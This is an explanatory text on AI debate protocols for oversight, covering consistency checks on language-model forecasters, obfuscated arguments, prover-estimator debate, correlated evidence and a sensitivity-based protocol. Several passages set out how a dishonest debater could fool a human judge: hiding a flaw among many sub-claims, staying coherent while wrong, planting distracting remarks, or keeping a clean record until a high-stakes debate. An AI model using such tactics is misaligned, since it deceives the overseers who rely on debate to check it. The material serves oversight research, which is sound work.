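For each check, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' average penalty and their squared error on the real outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between inconsistency and inaccuracy, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

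| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The chance of "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chances of A and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
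| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy. Some simple checks barely predicted it, and on the news questions, the models that handled opposites more consistently were slightly less accurate. The study covered only about a dozen forecasters. Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy comes from stronger models being better at most things, since errors on a general-knowledge test correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

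### Why more consistent models were not more accurate

If consistent models forecast better, making a model consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, finds the adjusted prices the trader would choose, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. They applied this correction up to four times in a row. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, especially opposites, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

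De Finetti's result explains part of this, because it guarantees an improvement only for the whole set of forecasts, while a user cares about one. Lowering the forecasts that the bridge will close and that it will stay open from 60 percent each to 50 percent each always reduces their total loss by 0.02. But if the bridge closes, the loss on the closing forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The adjustment also uses only the two percentages, which don't show whether the forecaster overestimated the chance of closing or of staying open.

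Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, supplied the missing information. For each question, a model wrote related ones, and a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered them all and gave its reasoning. They trained a smaller model to read the answers and reasoning together and revise the probabilities. On 1,587 new questions, this cut inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent, depending on the measure, and squared error by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7 percent. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones removed all the inconsistency they measured but cut the error by only 2.8 percent. Asking a model without this training to reconcile the answers also removed all of it but raised the error by 4 percent.

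Training for accuracy can improve consistency, though unevenly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts of real events. Its average arbitrage penalty on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15 percent. The penalty fell by 75 percent on the check of the probability that two events both happen, but the model became less consistent in the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite.

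Rewarding consistency directly is riskier because a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases, much as a debater could claim ignorance on every question. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that picks the checks it expects the forecaster to fail, which is close to what an opponent does in a debate. The adversary may have to keep finding larger sets of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that a model trained to avoid contradictions of a given complexity will avoid them in new examples, but will not avoid those one level more complex.

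### Asking one question at a time

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for every kind of inconsistency in a set of answers. They gave 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day, each in a separate session. They then used a standard optimisation method to find the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

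In one case, a model gave a 40 percent chance that the return would fall in a range just below zero, 38.33 percent that it would fall in the range just above, and 81.67 percent that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 78.33 percent, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit. Comparing the answers in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency, because any two of them can be true together, as with Swyneshed's respondent.

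The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In five repeated runs, 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so its inconsistency was mostly not random. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single message, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Keeping copies of a debater apart, as cross-examination does, therefore exposes contradictions that a debater can avoid when it sees all the questions together.

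Asking separate questions can also lead an honest debater to contradict itself. Remarks that should have made no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Some raised inconsistency about tenfold, and one of the largest effects came from mentioning the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. If a debate protocol penalised such contradictions, a dishonest opponent could put similar remarks in its questions to an honest debater. Fixed wording for the questions would prevent this.

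### Consistent but wrong

Unlike accuracy, consistency can earn or lose a debater points before anyone knows the truth. Andrews and Sarkar could score forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on events that will be settled by 2028. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the best available Dutch book as a training penalty, which requires no outcomes. In prover-estimator debate, a debater can similarly earn rewards from an opponent's inconsistency between rounds.

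Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models ranked very similarly on consistency and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But nobody had trained these models to look consistent, so we can infer little from this about a debater with a reason to mislead. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Ordinary errors can be just as consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports tests in which a model answered several variants of the same financial question. Sixty percent of the wrong answers scored at least 0.80 for consistency, a common threshold for trusting an answer. In more than three quarters of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

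A judge who rewarded only consistency could therefore prefer the worse forecaster. Suppose a second forecaster gives the bridge a 0 percent chance of closing and a 100 percent chance of staying open. Her answers are coherent, so no Dutch book can be made against her. If the bridge closes, her squared-error penalty is 2, while the forecaster who said 60 percent for both outcomes has a penalty of 0.52.

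## Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, argues for a claim, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The prover gains by correctly betting that one of those probabilities is too high or too low. These rewards rely on the fact that someone who knows more than a coherent forecaster can profit on average by betting against her, though nobody can be sure of a profit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 to address obfuscated arguments, and corrected it in July 2026.

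### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments in 2020, in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater would repeatedly split a false claim into smaller parts until the honest debater could tell that the conclusion was wrong but not which part was false. The rules made the honest debater choose one part to attack, and he lost if that part was true.

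For example, suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the Miller-Rabin test, which shows that the number is composite, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. He can't tell which, and if he guesses, he will usually pick a true one. Alice can't tell either, but she doesn't need to. If Bob could always choose the half containing the factor when she split the range in two, he would find the factor in about a thousand choices, so beating her every time is as hard as factoring.

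Factoring may be easier than people thought in 2020. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, which relies on factoring being hard.

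In November 2026 Google published a paper in which its AI system Cogentic presents a proof that improves a 1992 guarantee on the time needed to factor a number, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the proof by computer. Even if the proof is correct, the guaranteed time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length. The new formula also contains such a large constant that the 1992 guarantee is still better for a 617-digit number.

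If factoring turns out to be easy, the example fails, but Alice can build obfuscated arguments without number theory. Suppose she wants to defend the false claim that a bridge can carry ten tonnes. She picks a statement that both debaters think is about as likely as not, and makes two sub-claims:

- the beams are high-grade steel;
- if the beams are high-grade steel, the bridge can carry ten tonnes.

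The second sub-claim is false if the beams are high-grade steel and the first is false if they aren't, so exactly one is false and Bob can only guess which. Using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false, Alice can split each sub-claim again so that only one of the four pieces is false. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 pieces, and any piece the judge looks at has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Barnes, who sketched this method, has since said that it may not work for every claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

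Bob can tell the judge that the argument must contain a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is sound. Believing him would lead the judge to reject many honest arguments, while ignoring him would let obfuscated ones through.

### The rules

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The designer fixes the aggregation rule, the number of times Alice splits a claim (*d*), and a number ρ that controls how fast the stakes grow.

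1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, for example ten.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the sub-claims' truth values, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. The aggregation rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false, and Alice gains or loses according to how far the verdict lies from Bob's earlier probability.
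5. Alice picks a sub-claim. Bob's distribution implies a probability for it, and the debate returns to step 2 with this sub-claim and this probability.
6. After *d* splits, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. A human then decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true.

Number the rounds downwards, from *d* for the first to 0 for the last. In round *k*, Alice receives

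*a*(*v* − *p*)/ρ^*k*

where *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim and *v* is the verdict, which comes from the random draw in every round except the last, when the human supplies it. The number *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains.

Alice also receives a small starting reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if a random draw matches her answer. The draw comes out "true" with the probability Bob gave the main claim. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the starting reward is 1/64, and the stakes in the three rounds are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

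If the human's decision depends on evidence that only Alice can supply, a separate copy of her that hasn't seen the debate supplies it. As in cross-examination, the copy can't adapt its evidence to suit the point in dispute.

### What an inconsistency costs

Bob always has a legal reply, because the rules accept any distribution, and he nearly always has a consistent one. Suppose he gave the main claim 30 percent, and Alice splits it into ten sub-claims that must all hold. He can give 30 percent to all ten being true and 70 percent to all ten being false, which again implies 30 percent for the main claim. The same method works for every aggregation rule that some combinations satisfy and others don't.

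A joint distribution is coherent by construction, so Bob can be inconsistent only between rounds. He can change his mind after seeing a good argument, as Hamblin's players could, but he may be penalized for it. If he moves from 30 to 45 percent, he loses 0.15 times the stake on average if Alice had said "too low", and gains as much if she had said "too high".

Bob can also keep a false story consistent until the last round, much as a medieval respondent could. He is then penalized because the human compares his final probability with the truth.

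Alice also has a safe reply. If she says "about right" in every round, she keeps whatever she won at the start.

### One flaw among ten sub-claims

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob knows the main claim is false, so he gives it probability 0, and Alice gets no starting reward.

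Bob assigns a 10 percent probability to each of ten combinations, and in each one a different sub-claim is false and the other nine are true. Each sub-claim therefore has a 90 percent chance of being true. Because every combination contains a false sub-claim, the distribution still implies a probability of 0 for the main claim, and Alice gains nothing by accusing Bob of inconsistency.

She now picks a sub-claim, which the human will check, and bets on Bob's 90 percent:

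| Alice's bet | Sub-claim true (9 times in 10) | Sub-claim false (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too high" | loses 0.1 | gains 0.9 | 0 |
| "Too low" | gains 0.1 | loses 0.9 | 0 |

Splitting the sub-claim again doesn't help Alice. If she divides it into ten smaller ones and again hides any flaw, Bob assigns 90 percent probability to the case in which all ten are true and 1 percent to each case with a single flaw. Each smaller sub-claim then has a 99 percent chance of being true, and another split raises this to 99.9 percent. Bob never locates the flaw, and Alice never gains on average from her bets.

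Now suppose that Alice's main claim and all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob gives the same probabilities. She can pick any sub-claim, say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. An honest prover can therefore gain reward when Bob's doubt is unjustified, but a prover can't when his doubt is justified and even she doesn't know where the flaw is. The judge can't see this difference in a single debate, since the sub-claim checked will usually be true in both cases, but it appears in the average reward over many debates, which is what matters for training.

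### Where good estimates come from

In that example, Bob knew there was exactly one flaw and that it was equally likely to be anywhere. In a real debate he may not know whether the main claim is true, and Alice may have a faint idea of where her argument is weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever fixed strategy Alice uses, there are probabilities Bob can give that she can't distinguish from the truth.

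Indistinguishability is defined using tests. A test takes a question, Bob's distribution and one combination of truth values, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The combination is either a random draw from Bob's distribution or the actual truth. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test Alice could carry out, the average result over many questions differs by less than a small number δ between the two cases.

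Each of Alice's bets is a test of this kind. If the truth values came from Bob's own distribution, his probabilities would be exactly right and no bet could gain on average. Her bets can therefore gain only slightly more than zero on the real truth values.

To show that Bob has such probabilities, the proof builds them by gradient descent, a method that improves an answer through many small corrections:

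1. Start with equal probabilities for every combination, on every question.
2. Look for a test that tells the current probabilities apart from the truth.
3. If there is one, adjust the probabilities slightly so that the test works less well.
4. Repeat until no test works.

A standard theorem limits the number of corrections, because each successful test brings the probabilities closer to the truth. Instead of storing the final probabilities for every possible question, Bob can store the list of corrections and replay it for the question in front of him, consulting Alice's strategy as he goes. His circuit therefore doesn't need to be much larger than hers.

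But nobody can run this construction, because checking whether a test works requires the true answers to the sub-claims, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof shows that a small circuit for Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds something like it. Bob is in the same position as the medieval respondent, whose consistent reply always exists but may be hard to find.

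The circuit is also small only in a theoretical sense. The bound on its size is proportional to

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split, *n* is the length of the question and η is the most that a prover who always lies can earn on average. With ten sub-claims, three splits, ρ = 4 and an η small enough for the main result, this comes to more than a billion billion times *n*. A trained model might need far less, since the bound covers the worst case.

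The construction also requires Alice to fix her strategy first, because each correction responds to one of her possible bets. The defensive forecaster has a similar advantage, since she knows the questioner's rule before she gives her forecast.

### Why some true arguments still lose

Honest provers also need protection, because Bob can deny a true claim without contradicting himself. Suppose the main claim is true and has ten true sub-claims, which must all hold. Bob can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim 90 percent, using the distribution from the hidden-flaw example, in which exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and the one for each sub-claim is only ten points too low.

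Bob can do this because he is allowed to say how the errors are related. If he had treated the ten sub-claims as independent, 90 percent for each would imply 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, for the main claim. He would have been penalized for moving from 0 to 35 percent, but he avoids this by claiming that exactly one sub-claim is false.

Suppose Alice splits one sub-claim again, and Bob spreads his doubt over the ten new ones, giving each 99 percent. The human finds that the last sub-claim is true, and Bob loses 0.01. Whether this deters him depends on how much he saved at the start by denying the main claim:

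| Growth of stakes per round | An honest Bob pays | A Bob who denies the claim pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1/64, about 0.016 | 0.01 |
| Tenfold | 1/1,000, or 0.001 | 0.01 |

With fourfold growth, denying the truth is cheaper. With tenfold growth, it costs ten times as much as honesty.

Bob can make his errors smaller by spreading them over sub-claims, so the stakes have to grow at least as fast as the errors can shrink. Stability measures how much they can shrink. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth, his distribution gives the wrong verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρε. Li and colleagues credit the prover-estimator paper with introducing stability, which is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, explained in the next section.

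When all ten sub-claims must hold, ρ is 10, because ten errors of ten percentage points each can add up to complete certainty in the wrong answer. With a hundred sub-claims, ρ is 100.

A majority rule can be much more stable. Suppose there are twelve sub-claims, eight of them are true, and the main claim holds if at least seven are true. To deny the main claim, Bob has to say that at least two of the true sub-claims are false. He can divide the eight into four pairs and say that exactly one pair is false, with a 25 percent chance for each pair. He then gives each true sub-claim a probability of 75 percent. He has to be 25 points off on each of them to deny the main claim, so ρ is 4. Under the same rule, ρ is still 4 with 1,200 sub-claims of which 800 are true.

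The proof that an honest Alice is safe adds up Bob's errors. Suppose there are two splits, and Bob is off by *e* on the main claim, *f* on the sub-claim Alice picks first and *g* on the one she picks next. She always picks the sub-claim where he is furthest off, and she knows the direction of his error.

- At the start, Bob saves at most *e*/ρ³ by lying about the main claim.
- In the first round he pays at least (*e* − ρ*f*)/ρ².
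- In the second he pays at least (*f* − ρ*g*)/ρ.
- In the last he pays *g*.

The terms with *f* and *g* cancel, so his payments in the three rounds total at least *e*/ρ². This is ρ times what he saved, so he does best by being honest from the beginning.

### What the theorems guarantee

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' corrected version, completeness and soundness concern Alice's average reward. Doubly-efficient debate's guarantee is more direct because it concerns the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict.

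Completeness requires that, for most questions, the splits are ρ-stable and Alice can answer the main question and every sub-claim that could come up. If each condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. This holds however much computing power Bob has.

Soundness requires neither condition. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, no larger than the bound above, who keeps her average reward to at most

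(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Unstable arguments and unanswerable sub-claims can therefore cost an honest prover her reward, but they don't let a dishonest one win.

Together, the two results describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses a strategy knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. Suppose that stability holds for all but a fraction ε of questions, that Alice can answer the sub-claims for all but a fraction ε, and that both players are close enough to their best play. Then at every such equilibrium, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly.

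Honesty is not a dominant strategy for both players here, since Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice argues. The researchers therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she faces an opponent who has adapted to her. To get probabilities from a language model, they suggest sampling its answer several times or reading the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

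They also suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward. If Bob is playing well, an average close to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) means that Alice is usually telling the truth. Otherwise, a high reward could also mean that she has found lies he can't yet estimate properly.

The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three splits, Alice earns at least 1/256 when ρ is 4, but the guarantee is only 1/10,000 when each split produces ten sub-claims that must all hold. The second argument has 1,000 pieces at the bottom, so a human who checked one at random would catch a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. For such arguments, the protocol therefore gives a weaker training signal than spot checks.

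### The mistake in the first preprint

In the 2025 version, Bob estimated the sub-claims one at a time. A random draw settled whether the first was true, Bob gave a probability for the second given that result, and so on. When Alice picked a sub-claim, the next round started from this conditional probability. The corrected version starts from the marginal probability instead, which is the sub-claim's overall probability under Bob's distribution, regardless of the draws.

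The ten sub-claims with one hidden flaw show why this matters. Suppose Alice always picks the tenth.

- Nine times in ten, the draw makes one of the first nine false. Bob believes there is exactly one flaw, so he must now give the tenth sub-claim 100 percent. In reality it still has a 10 percent chance of being false, and Alice gains 0.1 on average by saying "too high".
- One time in ten, the draw makes the first nine true. Bob must now give the tenth 0 percent. In reality it has a 90 percent chance of being true, and Alice gains 0.9 on average by saying "too low".

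Overall, Alice gains 0.18 times the stake, although Bob's beliefs were exactly right and she does not know where the flaw is. The draw is a sample from Bob's opinions and contains no information about the world, but conditioning on it changes his probabilities as if it did. With marginal probabilities, Bob gives the tenth sub-claim 90 percent whatever the draw produces, and Alice gains nothing.

The correction also changed the definition of stability. The first preprint used conditional probabilities and required a ρ of one half, so that errors would shrink between the sub-claims and the main claim. An accompanying post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), gave the example that if Bob believes each sub-claim with 90 percent probability, he should believe the main claim with 95 percent. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, and with these no rule can guarantee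 such an increase, because Bob can claim a 10 percent chance that all the sub-claims are false together, which leaves the main claim at 90 percent. The corrected ρ is therefore at least 1, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ to compensate.

### Doubts about what it solves

In a comment on the post, Barnes said the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title somewhat misleading and didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original account.

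For Barnes, the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate protects Bob from the dishonest arguments, but an honest Alice with a fragile argument still does badly. Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must be correct.

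Barnes was commenting on the first version. The corrected version no longer excludes such proofs, since ρ can be as large as the number of steps, but when ρ is that large, the honest prover's reward is so small that the objection still has merit.

She thought the problem might be manageable because obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. They might be hard to build for most claims, or whatever the debaters know might usually have a short, stable argument behind it. Translation from a language that a model has learned without any human translations might be an exception, since the model could be right without having an argument people could follow. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

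The other possibility is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians often can't check every step of a long proof, but their concepts let them judge quickly whether a lemma is plausible. Nobody can similarly judge which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept some long, fragile arguments and reject others.

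Irving agreed with Barnes and said his team wanted more experiments with people, and datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because earlier studies had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes recommended testing whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, because studies that only look for a significant improvement over a baseline need many cheap, shallow debates, which may never reach the hard arguments.

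Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked whether her concern was instead that the proof shows only that a good Bob exists. He also proposed a test of how often stable arguments are available. In it, two debaters see a textbook proof and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge sees only the debate. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof of the same result, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like here.

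Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same set of heuristics, as copies of one model could. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar Bob who could see her reasoning or the information she had. But a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Cross-examination relies on a similar assumption. In the last round, a human judge with a predictable bias may also give Alice a way to win that has nothing to do with the truth.

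### Evidence that fails together

The first preprint offered a way to make fragile arguments stable. Alice would replace each question for the human with many questions about the same point, and the majority answer would count. If the pieces of evidence were independent, a theorem guaranteed that a stable split existed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol couldn't check for independence, and that with this method both safety and completeness depended on it.

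*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) examines what happens when errors aren't independent because one blind spot affects all the evidence, for instance when every item relies on the same flawed source. Suppose there are 101 pieces of evidence and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. If one blind spot causes all the errors, that chance is 10 percent, and adding more evidence doesn't reduce it. A judge who checks individual pieces finds the same error rate in both cases.

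Weaker correlations also limit the value of extra evidence. If the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of *c*, no number of pieces can reduce random variation more than 1/*c* independent pieces would. With a correlation of 0.01, a billion pieces reduce it only about as much as a hundred independent ones. Checking items one at a time would not reveal this correlation.

A partial blind spot can do more damage than a total one, which the post presents as the worst case. Suppose a blind spot makes a random 51 of the 101 pieces fail, just enough to reverse the majority. If it occurs in about 20 percent of debates, each piece is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong about twice as often as with a total blind spot.

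The corrected paper drops the theorem the post targets, and stability now depends only on the aggregation rule and on which sub-claims are true. For example, if two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, a majority rule is stable however the evidence is related. Correlated evidence can still mislead, because when the evidence shares a blind spot, a majority of the sub-claims may be true while the conclusion they are supposed to support is false. The debate would then settle on the wrong answer without either player making a bad move.

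The post's author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, calculating the largest error rate that correlation allows, and not relying on a majority when that rate is too high. This method needs a long record, and a patient prover could keep its record clean until a debate that mattered.

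## Debate with a sensitivity check on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate gives an honest prover with a fragile argument very little reward, and it rewards honesty only on average over many questions. In 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that rejects fragile arguments at the start and offers a guarantee on each question for the rest. In this protocol, Bob works out how easily a few wrong answers could overturn Alice's conclusion, rather than estimating probabilities. He then picks one of her answers at random for her to defend.

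### The rules

Before the debate, the designer fixes the aggregation rule, the number of times Alice splits a claim (*d*) and a limit on sensitivity (ρ).

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if the aggregation rule, applied to these answers, doesn't yield the answer she gave for the claim.
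3. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. She loses at once if the result is above ρ.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must stand by her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2 with this sub-claim.
5. After *d* splits, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers and loses if it doesn't.

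Only step 2 penalizes contradictions, and a liar can easily pass it. She knows the aggregation rule, so she can choose answers that produce the verdict she wants.

To stop a debater from splitting a claim into irrelevant sub-claims, Li and colleagues let the aggregation rule reject a split if people can't easily confirm that the sub-claims settle the claim. A debater who proposes such a split loses. The protocol's guarantees assume that every split the rule accepts is valid.

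### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption in her social science research project is justified. Under the agreed rule, it is justified if at least 50 of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Each paper gives one sub-claim, and Alice answers "true" for 66 of them.

A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Reversing 17 of her 66 "true" answers leaves 49, one short of a majority, so any 17 sub-claims she answered "true" form a sensitive block. Reversing only 16 leaves 50 and does not change the verdict.

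Fractional block sensitivity measures how many such blocks fit among the sub-claims when blocks may share them. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow. Written as a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum within limits that are also sums, it is:

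maximise Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks, where *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the answer would be the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here that is 3, because three blocks of 17 fit into 66 sub-claims with 15 left over. Fractional weights can use the leftovers. If the weight is spread evenly over every possible block of 17 so that each sub-claim carries a total of 1, the sub-claims' totals add up to 66. That sum counts each block's weight 17 times, so the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues round this to 4.

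If Alice answers "true" for only 50 papers, each of those answers is a sensitive block on its own, so the sensitivity is 50. If the rule instead requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, and she says they are, the sensitivity is 99.

### How Bob chooses a sub-claim

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the dual tells Bob what to check. It puts a weight *t*(*i*) on each sub-claim instead of each block:

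minimise Σ *t*(*i*) over all sub-claims, where *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 and the sub-claims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

In the majority example, Bob puts a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers and nothing on the others. Every block of 17 has a total weight of 1, and the overall total is again 66/17. The two programs always have the same answer, which *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces to a 2013 theorem by Avishay Tal. Bob divides each weight by the overall total to get his probabilities, so he picks each of the 66 papers with probability 1/66 and never picks the others.

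Bob can also pick sub-claims with unequal probabilities. Suppose a bridge can carry ten tonnes if its steel certificate is genuine and at least two of three load tests succeeded, and Alice answers "true" to all four sub-claims. The certificate alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of tests. Bob gives the certificate a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5, so he picks the certificate 40 percent of the time and each test 20 percent of the time. Whether the certificate is false or two tests failed, he has a 40 percent chance of picking a wrong answer. If he picked all four equally often, he would find a false certificate only 25 percent of the time.

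Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* corresponds to giving every answer the same weight.

To be sure of the majority verdict, a checker would have to confirm 50 of Alice's 66 papers. Bob needs to check far fewer, because he only has to find a wrong answer some of the time. Bob's number is nearly the same as one Scott Aaronson defined in 2008, the number of questions a checker who chooses at random needs to ask to test a proof from an untrusted source.

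### Where the lie has to go

Suppose that only 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so Alice's claim is false. One lie would give her the 50 papers she needs, but the sensitivity would then be 50, and with ρ = 4 she would lose at once. Claiming 65 wouldn't be enough either, since the sensitivity would be 65/16, just above 4. She has to claim at least 66, which means lying about at least 17. Bob picks one of the papers she claimed at random, and his chance of picking a lie is at least 17/66, or about 26 percent.

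The proof for other aggregation rules follows the same reasoning:

- If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, at least one of her answers to its sub-claims is wrong too, because correct answers would have produced the correct verdict.
- Reversing all her wrong answers would make every answer correct and so reverse the verdict. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block.
- The dual gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
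- Alice must now defend a wrong answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies.

After *d* splits, the probability is at least 1/ρ^*d* that Alice has already lost or that the judge is looking at a sub-claim she answered wrongly. She can stay consistent only by supporting each wrong answer with another, until she reaches one that the judge can check. The liar who miscounted the primes had the same problem, but in that example Bob had to know which half of the range contained the lie, while here he only needs to understand the structure of the argument.

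With three splits, the chance of catching a lie in one debate depends heavily on the kind of argument:

| Alice's answers | Sensitivity of each split | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority needed | 66/17, rounded to 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
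| 99 of 99 true, all needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The last two rows apply only if the designer sets ρ high enough to allow such arguments. Splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims at three levels gives 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom. When all of them must hold, a judge who read every one would be certain to find the flaw, with a third of the work of 2.9 million debates.

Alice can sometimes get a long chain of reasoning past the check by splitting it in stages. A split into four sub-claims that must all hold has a sensitivity of 4, so with ρ = 4 and three splits she can defend a chain of up to 64 steps. If one step is wrong, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching it, which is the guaranteed minimum. A chain of 99 steps needs a fourth split, which lowers the guaranteed chance of catching a lie to 1 in 256.

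### When the truth is fragile

An honest Alice can lose without contradicting herself or saying anything false. This happens when exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, or when she presents a sound 99-step proof in a single split.

Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction because people's judgements about individual papers are uncertain, so an argument that depends on every one of them being right deserves suspicion. This reasoning is less convincing for mathematics, where a long proof can be reliable even though every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could have debaters supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical claims and debate the rest.

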